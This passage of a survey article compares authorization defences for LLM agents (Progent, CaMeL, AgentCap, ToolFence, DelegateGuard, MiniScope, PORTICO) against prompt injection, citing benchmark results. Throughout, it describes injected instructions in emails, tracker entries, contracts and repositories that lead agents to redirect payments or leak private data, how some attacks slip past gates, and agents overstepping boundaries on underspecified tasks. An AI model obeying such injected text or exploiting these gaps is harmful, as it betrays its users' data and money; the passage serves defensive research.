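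Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injected instructions in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. With GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it. On the ASB benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

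In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When the first policy was never updated, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, so the policy written from the user's request provides most of the protection. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions. Automation requires extra model calls, one to write the first policy and up to two more after each tool call.

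*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, and that injected text in a tool's result might lead the update mechanism to relax them. The solver prevents harmful relaxations only if whoever reviews the expansions refuses the bad ones. The definition of narrowing leaves another gap, because the rules compare values without recording where they came from. Suppose a policy already allows posts to any Slack user, and an attacker can alter the result of the account lookup. A change that limits posts to the attacker's account then counts as a narrowing, and Progent applies it without review.

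### Tags on data values

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, keeps that record. It uses "capability" to mean a tag on a piece of data, not a right to use a resource. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the design. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A separate interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model, which cannot call tools, extracts it. The interpreter stores the result in a variable tagged with its sources and the readers allowed to see it. Just before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

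For the Friday report, the plan would read the tracker, have the quarantined model summarise the entries, and mail the summary to the address in the user's request. An instruction hidden in an entry could distort the summary but couldn't add a tool call, because the plan was written before the tracker was read. If only two engineers were allowed to read an entry, a policy could compare them with the members of the mailing list and block the email.

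The evidence on CaMeL here comes from the makers of rival systems. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026, *ToolFence*) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with four models, and no attack succeeded. But with one of the four, Qwen3-max, it completed only 43.1% of tasks without an attack, compared with 66.3% for an undefended agent. On 200 AgentDojo cases, a task took 81.7 seconds on average, nearly 13 times as long as without a defence, because CaMeL calls the model repeatedly to generate code.

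*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. In its tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL completed 37.5% with its policies on and about twice as many with them off, but some injections succeeded without the policies. The paper also points out that when a plan fails, CaMeL retries in a loop outside the checked interpreter. The interpreter treats the new attempt as free of untrusted influence, even though it depends on error messages from the failed one. CaMeL censors these messages to reduce the risk of a leak, but without a formal guarantee.

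CaMeL also makes replacing a provider harder. The privileged model has to write code that reads a tool's output without having seen that output, so it needs to know the format in advance. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, both the original and the extended version needed tool descriptions that specify the format. The paper calls this a modest one-time job for a given set of tools. But if a company switches to a tracker that returns its entries in a different format, someone has to rewrite the description, even if the tool's name and arguments stay the same.

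### Short-lived signed tokens

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, leave the agent's usual loop in place and issue a separate permit for each tool call. The model proposes a call and declares an intent, such as `pay_bill`. A policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token, and a gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. The token is the tuple

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

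The token holds a serial number j, the agent u, the action a, the resource r, the declared intent i and the session s. It also holds the agent's trust score θ, the issue time q, the expiry time e and the number of calls b that it allows. P lists the other capabilities that the agent must already hold, G lists the groups of capabilities that it may not combine, and ρ refers to the log entry for the decision. The gateway uses the token's signature to detect any alteration. It also checks that the token has not expired, has calls left, belongs to the agent presenting it and has not been revoked.

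The engine issues a token only if all of these hold:

- The engine has not locked the agent out.
- The capability is in the catalogue.
- The sensitive arguments have an acceptable origin.
- The policy lists the declared intent for this capability.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds the prerequisites in the same session.
- The new token would not create a forbidden combination.

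The sample policy for `send_money` limits a token to one call within 30 seconds and requires the agent to already hold a token for checking the balance. It also protects the `recipient` argument. AgentCap records which values came from trusted sources, such as the user's request, and which came from untrusted text. The engine rejects the call if the recipient's account appears only in an email that the agent read, but accepts it if the user's request names the same account.

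The intent check is weak against an attacker who controls the model, because the model supplies the intent and the attacker can choose any intent on the list. The trust score has a different problem: a single mistaken refusal could stop a legitimate task. Every refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, and every normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and its maximum of 1. An agent starts at 0.8, the minimum the sample policy requires for payments. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and by the paper's formula the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes in a row before it can make payments again.

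Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the design on all 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo. The attack success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. On tasks without attacks, the completion rate fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 23.24% to 8.63% with GPT-4o and from 11.95% to zero with GPT-5.4, but completion without attacks fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points, respectively. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and checking one took 80, so the delay is negligible next to a model's response time.

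Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent's released code on the same AgentDojo cases. With GPT-4o, it completed 68.04% of the tasks without attacks, compared with 78.35% for AgentCap and about 81% with no defence. They attribute the loss to rules that permit only the values the policy model predicted, so a legitimate call with any other value fails. Their result contradicts Shi and colleagues' finding that Progent barely reduces task completion.

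The comparison favours AgentCap in one respect, because its policy for each AgentDojo domain was written by hand from the tool schemas and the benchmark's own task descriptions, then frozen. Progent used a model to write policies as the tasks came in, which is closer to how an agent works when its tasks aren't known in advance. Each result comes from a single run. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o only made the agent write something, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent. Others used arguments or fields that were left unmarked in the policy by mistake.

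### One payment, one capability

The ToolFence design makes a grant about as narrow as it can be. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company BillPay. An isolated model turns the request q into the capability

γ_pay = ( send_money ↦ FINANCIAL, { recipient ↦ attest(q), amount ↦ attest(q) }, κ = 1 )

This grant permits one use (κ = 1) of one tool with a financial effect, and both arguments must exactly match the values in the user's request. The isolated model receives tool schemas that the host has reviewed instead of the servers' own descriptions, and it receives no outside text. The gate refuses a call to pay $100 to Mallory because the recipient doesn't match, even though the tool and the amount do.

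The gate reserves the grant's single use before it sends a payment. If the payment succeeds, the use is gone, and if the gate can verify that no money moved, the agent gets the use back. If the connection breaks and nobody knows whether the money left, the use stays reserved until someone finds out. A gate that counted only confirmed payments might let the agent pay twice.

Li and colleagues tested their system with and without its conditions on arguments. On ASB with Llama3.3-70B, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system. Removing the conditions raised this to 24.0%, because an attacker could then keep the approved tool and change the recipient. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, attack success fell from 21.2% to zero, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, and tasks took 1.63 times as long as without a defence.

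Limiting a grant to exact values does not help when the user supplies a wrong one. In one AgentDojo task, the user's own request gives the attacker's account as that of a new landlord, and ToolFence let the payment through. ToolFence did much worse on the AgentLAB benchmark, where attackers spread their instructions over many records and 29.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded. When an agent needs a capability that the original plan lacks, a second, isolated model can approve it. Instructions spread over several records can make a harmful step look necessary to the task, so the second model may approve too much. Without this way of adding capabilities, however, the share of tasks completed on ASB fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

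### Passing a capability to another agent

The Friday agent might hand the formatting and mailing to a helper agent. The helper should get only the right to mail the team, and should lose it when the Friday agent does.

Macaroons, a credential format that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues published in 2014 for cloud services, let a holder cut down a credential without contacting whoever issued it. A service with a secret key K issues a credential with an identifier and a signature. The holder can append conditions, called caveats, such as "only to the team's list" or "before 6 p.m. on Friday". Each caveat c changes the signature:

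s₀ = HMAC(K, id),  sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Anyone with the key can compute an HMAC, but nobody can recover the key from the result. The Friday agent passes the new signature to the helper and keeps the old one to itself. The helper can add more caveats but can't remove existing ones, because that would require the earlier signature. When the helper uses the credential, the service recomputes the chain of signatures from K and checks every caveat.

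AgentCap applies the same principle to signed tokens. A child's token must name the same action and resource as its parent's, allow no more calls, expire no later, and permit fewer further steps of delegation. Since the resource must stay the same, an agent that may mail the whole team can't give a helper the right to mail just one member. The rule compares each child only with its parent, so by itself it wouldn't stop an agent with one permitted call from giving one call to each of three helpers. A gateway would have to count their calls together.

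DelegateGuard allows narrower grants. It describes a grant as

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

where h is the holder, p the purpose, L the labels of the data the holder may carry, O the permitted operations, S the permitted destinations, d the remaining delegation depth, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant. A child's purpose must fall within its parent's. Its labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of its parent's, and its depth must be smaller. Tran-Truong and colleagues use the example of a user who wants a summary of a confidential contract. The main agent lets a formatting agent handle confidential clauses and reply to the user. A hidden sentence in the contract asks for the clauses to go to an outside address, but that address isn't among the formatter's destinations, and the formatter can't create a child that has it.

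Revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it. This matters because a helper may start work after the user has cancelled the task. A plain list of allowed tools would let the helper finish, because the tool would still be on the list.

In 45 attacked runs with Qwen2.5-7B, data leaked in 38 without a gate and in nine with DelegateGuard. The agents completed all 45 tasks when they weren't attacked, and each decision took one or two microseconds. The nine leaks with DelegateGuard all happened in a code review task, where the agent was allowed to post comments that outsiders could read. The attacker had it post the secret in a comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no gate can prevent this without reading the content. A harmless comment and one containing a secret have the same holder, purpose, operation, labels and destination, so a gate that checks only these must treat them alike.

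The first grant in the chain matters most. When the researchers added a single outside address to that grant "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the gate worked as before.

### What the MCP specification covers

MCP's own authorization rules build on OAuth, a widespread standard for giving one program limited access to another. A client obtains an access token, which can carry scopes, short strings such as `mail.send`. A scope can separate sending mail from reading the mailbox, but it can't express most of what the gates above check. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that the November 2025 revision of MCP covers access to a server and checks that a token was meant for that server, but doesn't standardise the intent of a call, the origin of its arguments, the steps that must come first, or forbidden combinations.

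A company could invent a narrower scope, such as `mail.send.team`, but the mail service defines what that scope allows. Another provider may not recognise it or may interpret it more broadly. If a grant's limits must stay the same after a change of provider, a gate must enforce them itself.

According to Liu, the July 2026 revision of MCP lets a server request approval by answering a call with a form for the user and a string that records the state of the request. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer and the same string. If the string affects authorization, the server must protect it against tampering. If an operation may happen only once, the server must also accept the string only once. The specification recommends, but does not require, that servers tie the string to the user, the original request and an expiry time. Without those ties, an approval for one message might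 be accepted for another. MCP does not prevent servers or gateways from enforcing stricter rules.

### Removing the checks one at a time

Liu's benchmark tests which of these checks a gate needs. It contains 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks, and the script always attempts the attack, so the results don't depend on how easily a model can be tricked. With no checks, all 18 attacks succeeded. A more typical arrangement combines ownership checks, approval prompts and scans for suspicious text. With it, 11 attacks succeeded when the user approved every request. When the user declined every request, three attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 14 of the 25 tasks.

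Two gates stopped all the attacks and let all the tasks finish. One was Liu's runtime, HCP, which keeps grants and data in one place. The other was a separate gateway that enforces the same conditions but shares none of HCP's policy or runtime code. In these cases at least, the conditions a gate checks matter more than its architecture.

Liu then removed 16 checks from HCP, one at a time. After each removal, Liu reran the full set of attacks and ran targeted tests of single conditions. The table leaves out four removals that concern protocol versions, message headers and the visibility of the tool list. A handle here is a reference to stored data.

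| Check removed | Additional attacks that succeeded | Targeted tests that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The call matches a grant | 6 | 10 |
| The handle belongs to the caller | 2 | 1 |
| The handle is still live | 1 | 2 |
| The destination accepts this category of data | 1 | 0 |
| The approval belongs to this caller | 1 | 0 |
| The approval works only once | 1 | 1 |
| The approval applies to this exact request | 0 | 1 |
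| The approval has not expired | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody has altered the approval's state | 0 | 1 |
| The operation needs approval at all | 0 | 1 |
| Trusted code works out the real resource | 0 | 1 |
| The runtime keeps an audit log | 0 | 0 |

Matching calls to grants was clearly the most important check. A check with a zero in the middle column may still be necessary, because the suite may contain no attack that depends on that check alone. When Liu removed the code that works out the real resource, none of the 18 attacks succeeded, but in a targeted test the caller named a false resource and read data without permission. A similar gap in testing may explain why removing a central check from Agent libOS caused no unauthorized effects.

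In 24 AgentDojo tasks with live models, the two gates blocked all ten calls that deepseek-v4-pro made in pursuit of an attacker's goal, seven at the separate gateway and three at HCP. They also blocked 40 calls that did not serve an attacker's goal, mostly because a date, title or channel name differed from the benchmark's solution. In 13 sessions, the agent failed a task that it had completed without a gate. Liu had built the grants from the benchmark's solutions, so they were stricter than most real ones would be. The gates added little time, about 0.3 milliseconds for copying a file through HCP.

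Neither gate tracked text once the agent had read it. An agent that read a private note in full could paste it into a message to any permitted recipient. Liu could prevent this by giving the agent only a handle to the note, which it could pass to approved destinations without seeing the text. But then the agent couldn't show the note to a user who was entitled to read it.

Both gates also rely on an adapter, the code that connects the gate to a tool, to report correctly which resource a call will reach and what effect it will have. HCP runs adapters in the same process as the gate, so a malicious adapter could change the grants.

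## How small should a grant be, and when should it end?

Every gate in the previous section enforces a grant that somebody has already written. If that grant lets the Friday agent mail anyone, the gate will let through a message to a stranger. So whoever writes the grant must decide how much the agent may do and for how long.

Surapani and colleagues list five parts of a grant that a designer can restrict: the tools the agent sees, the tools it may call at the current step, the arguments it may pass, the amount of data returned to the model, and the authority a helper agent receives. For the Friday report, the arguments matter most, because mailing the team and mailing a stranger differ only in the value of `to`.

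### Asking a person

The user knows better than any program what the task is for, so most products ask the user for permission. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes four arrangements in use at the end of 2025. When a user connected Anthropic's assistant Claude to a custom MCP server, the client showed the function and arguments of every call and waited for approval. OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only about operations it classed as high-risk, such as network access. The connectors in ChatGPT and Claude, which are ready-made links to services like Gmail, asked once, at setup. People who built their own agents often got no prompts. They had to set each permission by hand and tended to grant too much because it was easier.

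Asking for permission only once produces large grants. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with a classic access token carrying the scope `repo`. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository.

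Asking for approval every time demands more attention than people can give. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure from the developer of one coding agent, whose users approved 93% of permission prompts. Careful users might well approve that many, since most requests from an agent doing legitimate work should be approved, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. To tell careful users from careless ones, a researcher would have to mix harmful requests in with the good ones and count the refusals. But the prompts also give users little information to judge by. According to Parkinson and colleagues, an approval step rarely takes account of what authority the agent already holds or how often it has asked, so the tenth extension of that authority looks the same as the first.

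### Asking a model

A model could read the user's request and write the grant, as in Progent and ToolFence. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge which permissions a task needs. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 tasks for an agent working at a computer's command line. The model gets the instruction and the environment, and must state which files the agent may read, write and execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs checked whether the agent could finish the task with the permissions the model stated and whether an attack succeeded.

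Frontier models left out permissions that a later command needed, and they also granted access to sensitive files that the task never used. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous won't fix this, since it would trade one mistake for the other. Letting the models reason for longer didn't fix it either. Each model only became more consistent in its own kind of error, so models with broad policies kept exposing files and models with tight policies kept breaking tasks.

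Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two steps. The model first simulates the task from start to finish and lists everything it might touch. It then checks whether the task needs each item and how sensitive that item is. Among models that tended towards tight policies, success on tasks with sensitive files improved by up to 15.8%. Attacks succeeded less often with every model they tested.

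Limiting a grant is difficult partly because the user's request may not contain enough information to set the limits. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of coding agent and model on underspecified tasks, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs the agent crossed at least one boundary on what it should do. Hints about how much damage an action could cause barely made the agents less likely to act. If a user says "delete the old branches" without specifying which ones are old, a model that writes the grant has to guess just as the agent does.

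Some designs at least prevent attackers from influencing the guess about what authority a task needs. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a coding agent's model predicts this authority before it sees any repository text or tool output. The host checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task, which also limits the authority that helper agents can receive. An instruction hidden in a file therefore can't influence the ceiling, but the model also has to make its prediction without seeing the files. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) aims for even narrower grants. As in ToolFence, a user who asks for one transfer authorises only that transfer. Surapani and colleagues object that how to slice a request into operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for a wider slice than the user meant.

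### Computing the smallest set

MiniScope replaces the model's judgement with a calculation. It starts from the OAuth scopes that a service such as Gmail already publishes, and from the service's documentation of which operations each scope allows. The agent submits its plan as a list of calls. A solver then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows:

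minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), over all scopes v

subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1, over the scopes v that allow call e, for every call e in the plan

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a plan has to read an issue and list the project's members. The scope `issues` allows three operations, including reading an issue, and `members` allows three others, including listing members. A scope called `project` allows four operations, including both that the plan needs. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would allow 3 + 3 = 6 operations, while `project` allows only 4, so the solver selects `project`. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations each have more than one chain of scopes leading to them.

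Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with five language models, which received the same plans and lists of scopes. The requests were synthetic and covered ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Three commercial models from 2025 found the smallest set for 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20–34%. GPT-5's sets allowed, on average, 3–12% more operations than necessary, depending on the type of request. The excess reached 119% for the open model Qwen3-30B on requests that involved several applications. Misleading scope names caused some of the errors. In Outlook, for instance, `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't include all of `Mail.Read`, though its name suggests that it does. The comparison treated the solver's answers as correct, so it couldn't have revealed any errors by the solver.

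More telling, perhaps, is what Zhu and colleagues found when they ran the solver on connectors already in use. Six of them requested more than their advertised tools needed:

| Connector | Operations allowed by the permissions it requested | Operations allowed by the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
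| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

The Gmail connector in ChatGPT could change and delete mail, even though its interface offered only reading. The companies may have changed these settings since December 2025. Some of the Skills that agents load also have more authority than they need. *SkillScope* (2026) checked 68,312 published Skills with software and confirmed 6,590, almost one in ten, as over-privileged.

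The calculation finds the smallest scope by counting operations as if they were all equally dangerous. A scope with two operations, one of which empties the mailbox, therefore counts as smaller than a scope with three ways to read it. Zhu and colleagues let developers weight operations differently, but then somebody has to choose the weights. Comparing the sets directly doesn't always settle which is smaller either, because each may contain an operation the other lacks. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues never discuss whether the solver's best answer is the only one. It also mentions a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, whose reviewers discarded scenarios when they couldn't say which tool had the higher privilege, which a real system can't do with a user's task.

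The solver's result also depends on the plan, which comes from a model that MiniScope treats as untrusted. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to answer an email about an event. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan, so the smallest set of permissions for the plan includes deleting mail. MiniScope stops the attack only because it then prompts the user for full access to the mailbox and the user refuses. The protection therefore depends on the user reading the prompt. If the attack stays within a scope that the user has already granted, no prompt appears. A mail service's scope for sending typically covers any recipient, so MiniScope as built wouldn't keep the Friday report inside the team.

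### Asking what the next step needs

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, measure need one step at a time. A person first describes each tool by the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk, and the authorizations it depends on. The tool `send_email` might depend on the fact `recipient_confirmed`. Let s be the set of facts established so far, R the facts a tool requires and α its authorizations. A tool that can change something is visible to the agent only if it lies on a shortest useful path to the goal and

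R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s

An agent that has to summarise a message is never shown `send_email`, because summarising doesn't require it. The Friday agent would be shown it only once the report exists and trusted code has confirmed the team's address.

When several paths lead to the goal, the system adds up the cost and the risk of each:

score = Σ cost + λ · Σ risk

Each tool adds 1 + λ × risk to a path's score, and a lower score is better. The risk is 0 if the tool only reads, 1 if it makes a change that the user can easily undo, and 4 if the effect is irreversible or visible to outsiders. The operator sets λ higher for more caution, and the default is 2. For example, suppose one path searches and then reads, while another makes a single irreversible deletion. With λ = 0, the deletion scores 1 and the reading path scores 2, so the deletion ranks first. With λ = 2, the reading path ranks first because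 it still scores 2, while the deletion scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested this on their own benchmark and then with seven hosted models. No high-risk tool became visible without authorization, and injected instructions produced none of the high-risk calls they targeted, while the agents still completed tasks that properly required such tools. The protection failed when injected text could set the authorization facts itself. If a tool that reads email can write `recipient_confirmed` based on an email's contents, an attacker can satisfy the authorization check by sending an email. The method also needs good tool descriptions. The two people who labelled the benchmark's tools disagreed about some of them, such as whether creating a draft is harmless, and chose the higher risk level in each case.

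### What a grant that is too small costs

Tight limits can make agents fail at legitimate work, as they did in AuthBench. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran 12 coding agents through the same command-line tasks under increasingly strict company security rules, including read-only file systems and restricted network access. The effects on performance and cost differed from model to model, so a company can't assume a grant that suits one model will suit another.

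The other drawback is that the user has to answer the agent's requests for more access. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent with several types of user. Between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on how readily the user chose "always allow". A simulated security-minded user had to confirm about a quarter as often as under a rule that asked about each operation separately. MiniScope needs fewer confirmations because its permissions are coarser, so each approval covers more. The simulated users were rules or language models, which don't get tired, so the simulation can't measure whether people would read the prompts.

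Parkinson and colleagues want to give agents a reason to ask for less authority, which they say agents now lack. They cite a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. Under their proposal, called elastic least privilege, the agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more authority for a fixed time, up to a limit set by its owner. While the agent holds the extra authority, it uses up a slowly refilling budget at a rate of 1 for reading, 3 for writing, and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. The model is shown these rates when it plans, and it can return authority early to save its budget. Repeated requests use more of the budget, and if the agent keeps needing the same authority, the owner gets a proposal to add it to the baseline.

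Whether a language model would economise is an open question, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge. A model manipulated by an attacker certainly wouldn't, so a separate program keeps the budget and ends the loans. An administrator chooses the prices, which don't measure expected harm. Still, the scheme is a sensible approach to the 93% problem, because the person would see fewer prompts, and the remaining ones would concern lasting changes.

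### How long authority outlives its use

A grant of the right size can still last too long. After the Friday agent has read the tracker for the last time, its right to read the tracker serves no purpose, but an injected instruction could still use it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, call this privilege creep and propose a way to measure it. At each step t of a task, let A be the set of capabilities the agent can reach and P the set that this step requires. Capability-step exposure counts the unnecessary ones and adds them up over the whole task:

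CSE = Σₜ |Aₜ ∖ Pₜ|

In their example, the agent reads an object (r), changes a configuration (c) and sends a message (m), and each step needs only its own capability.

| When the agent receives and loses authority | Step 1, needs r | Step 2, needs c | Step 3, needs m | CSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start, kept to the end | r, c, m: 2 unnecessary | r, c, m: 2 | r, c, m: 2 | 6 |
| Each capability on demand, kept to the end | r: 0 | r, c: 1 | r, c, m: 2 | 3 |
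| Each capability for its own step only | r: 0 | c: 0 | m: 0 | 0 |

All three arrangements permit the same work, so a test that checked only whether each call had permission would give the same result for all three.

Yu and colleagues then applied the measure to 12 workflows they had written, four each for storage, communication and cloud operations. They added a fourth arrangement, in which the agent can reach every capability in the domain. They also counted separately the exposure that remains after a capability's last use and the capabilities the agent still holds when the task ends. The figures are means per workflow.

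| Arrangement | CSE | Part of it that is left over after use | Capabilities held after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Whole-task grant | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Grants on demand | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Grants that expire at each step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is the most useful. Cutting full access down to a whole-task grant removes a great deal of exposure, and granting on demand halves what is left, but only expiry or revocation reduces the 13 units of authority that the agent has finished with. Privilege creep therefore hasn't changed when the total falls from 117 to 13, though a developer who sees that drop might conclude that it is nearly solved.

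The numbers are weak evidence about real agents, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Every step in the 12 workflows needs one capability, and no workflow needs the same one twice. A whole-task grant for n steps must therefore score n(n − 1), and grants on demand must score half of that, so 26 and 13 follow from the lengths of the workflows. The expiring policy's zeros are also built in, because Yu and colleagues listed in advance what each step needs and gave the policy that list. A real system would have to work out the needs itself and would face the difficulties that AuthBench found. Real tasks also have retries, branches and files that the agent must open again.

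In a small test with a live model, Qwen2 7B had to read a message in a simulated mailbox, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After the approved send, a delivery receipt arrived with an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to send this second message in all 12 attacked runs. It went out in all nine runs with lasting grants and in none of the three with expiring grants, where the gate blocked it and the model went on to archive the original. Here too, the expiring policy had the right answer built in. The three runs under each policy followed an identical sequence, so they count as one observation per policy.

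The gate checked only the name of the capability, and it blocked this attack because the instruction came just after the right to send had lapsed. Had the instruction come one step earlier, the gate could have let it through. A grant limited to the proper recipient would have blocked the outsider at any step, however long the grant lasted. For the Friday report, then, limiting the address gives more protection than an early expiry. Expiry is most useful when the scope of a grant is hard to narrow, as when an agent needs to edit a whole directory for ten minutes.

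### Ending a grant when its reason ends

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces PORTICO, a system that doesn't need the answer for every step. It sits between a coding agent and its tools and follows a contract that people write before the task begins. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may ask for later, what it may never access, and which events end a temporary grant.

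In the running example, the agent has to pass a new timeout setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`. At first it can use only the API file, its test and the test command. It asks to read some packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses because the contract rules them out. It then asks for the serialization file, which the contract allows on request. PORTICO issues handles, which the agent uses to edit the file. Each handle is an opaque reference that stands for one file and one kind of access during one period. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles from the model's options and refuses any later call that uses them.

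The event has to come from a source that the model doesn't control. PORTICO accepts the result of a test that it launched, a signal from the program that manages the workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person. The model's own statement that the subtask is complete has no effect, because otherwise an attacker who had fooled the model could keep a grant open or get a new one.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, both versions completed the task and stayed within the contract. When the agent then tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the copy allowed all ten. Six further cases with a live model covered file writes, changes to version-control data and network traffic. The copy carried out all six actions attempted after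 the grant closed, and PORTICO carried out none. This was to be expected of a system without revocation, so the more interesting result is that both versions did equally well before the grant closed.

In other tests, revoking grants reduced the number of tasks completed. On 42 runs with contracts for real open-source projects, PORTICO finished 31 tasks, while the version that kept its grants finished all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and sometimes the model didn't ask again. In a larger set of 185 runs on constructed coding tasks, agents using PORTICO completed 161 and agents with a fixed list of allowed tools completed 180, though those with the fixed list went outside the contract in about 8% of runs. When Santos-Grueiro turned off PORTICO's option to request more access during a run, success fell from 87% to 21%. This drop is probably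 the best argument for starting with a small grant and allowing temporary extensions.

PORTICO recorded no violations in any of these suites. The same contract set PORTICO's limits and defined what counted as a violation, so this result shows that PORTICO enforces its contracts, but not whether people write good ones. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long writing good contracts takes. Revoking a grant also can't undo an action already under way or take back information the model has already received.

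For a standing job, a company can combine an event with a date. The grant "may send mail to the team" might run until the project ends in December, so that a manager has to review it then. Until that date, the right to send could become active each Friday when the report is ready and lapse when the mail system confirms delivery. The end date guards against forgotten grants. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes this problem in its top ten for MCP as "scope creep", meaning temporary or loosely defined permissions that grow over time until an agent can do far more than anyone intended.

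### When permitted calls add up

Small, short-lived grants can still be harmful in combination. Parkinson and colleagues recount a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub. A malicious instruction in a public repository led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The user had allowed the agent to read public text, read private code and write to public pages, but nobody had approved moving private code to a public page. No single call did that, and each one looked like an ordinary read or write.

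Expiry doesn't prevent this. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's issue in step 1, reads a confidential file in step 2 and posts a public comment in step 3, and each capability expires when its step ends. If each step needed its capability, the exposure is zero by Yu and colleagues' measure. But the model's context still contains the stranger's instruction and the confidential file when it writes the comment. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that their risk labels, which apply to single tools, don't capture the danger of combining tools that are harmless alone.

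One remedy is to limit what may come together in a session. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two, which names three properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that reaches outsiders or changes something. A session may have any two of them. The record of properties never shrinks, so an agent that has once held access to a confidential file counts as exposed to sensitive data even after its access has ended. It starts afresh only when the system discards everything the model has read. The price of borrowing authority rises as a session approaches the limit. With a fraction φ of the three properties present, the multiplier is

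s = 1 / (1 − φ)

which gives 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. For all three it would be infinite, and the system refuses the request before it calculates any price.

The rule would have stopped the GitHub attack, but it also blocks much legitimate work. The Friday agent reads a tracker in which strangers can file issues, and it sends mail. If the tracker also holds one confidential entry, the agent has all three properties and can't send its report. The company would have to keep either confidential entries or strangers' entries away from the agent. A more precise rule would track each piece of data, as CaMeL's tags and Agent libOS's labels do, and block only messages that contain the confidential entry.

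Other designs, such as AgentCap's tokens, list the forbidden combinations directly. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines such a list with a limit on each role's permissions and a classifier that estimates what the current task needs. A list covers only the combinations somebody thought of, and it has to include those that span several agents. If one agent can read the salary file and another can post to the company's website, the first can send the salaries to the second to publish, and neither breaks a rule about its own permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing how the permissions of all a company's agents could combine before any of them runs, and marking the combinations that call for an approval step or a redesign. In Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, a helper agent inherits its parent's record of properties, but the record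 doesn't follow data that an agent hands to an unrelated agent.

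## Who picks the implementation, and can the choice add authority?

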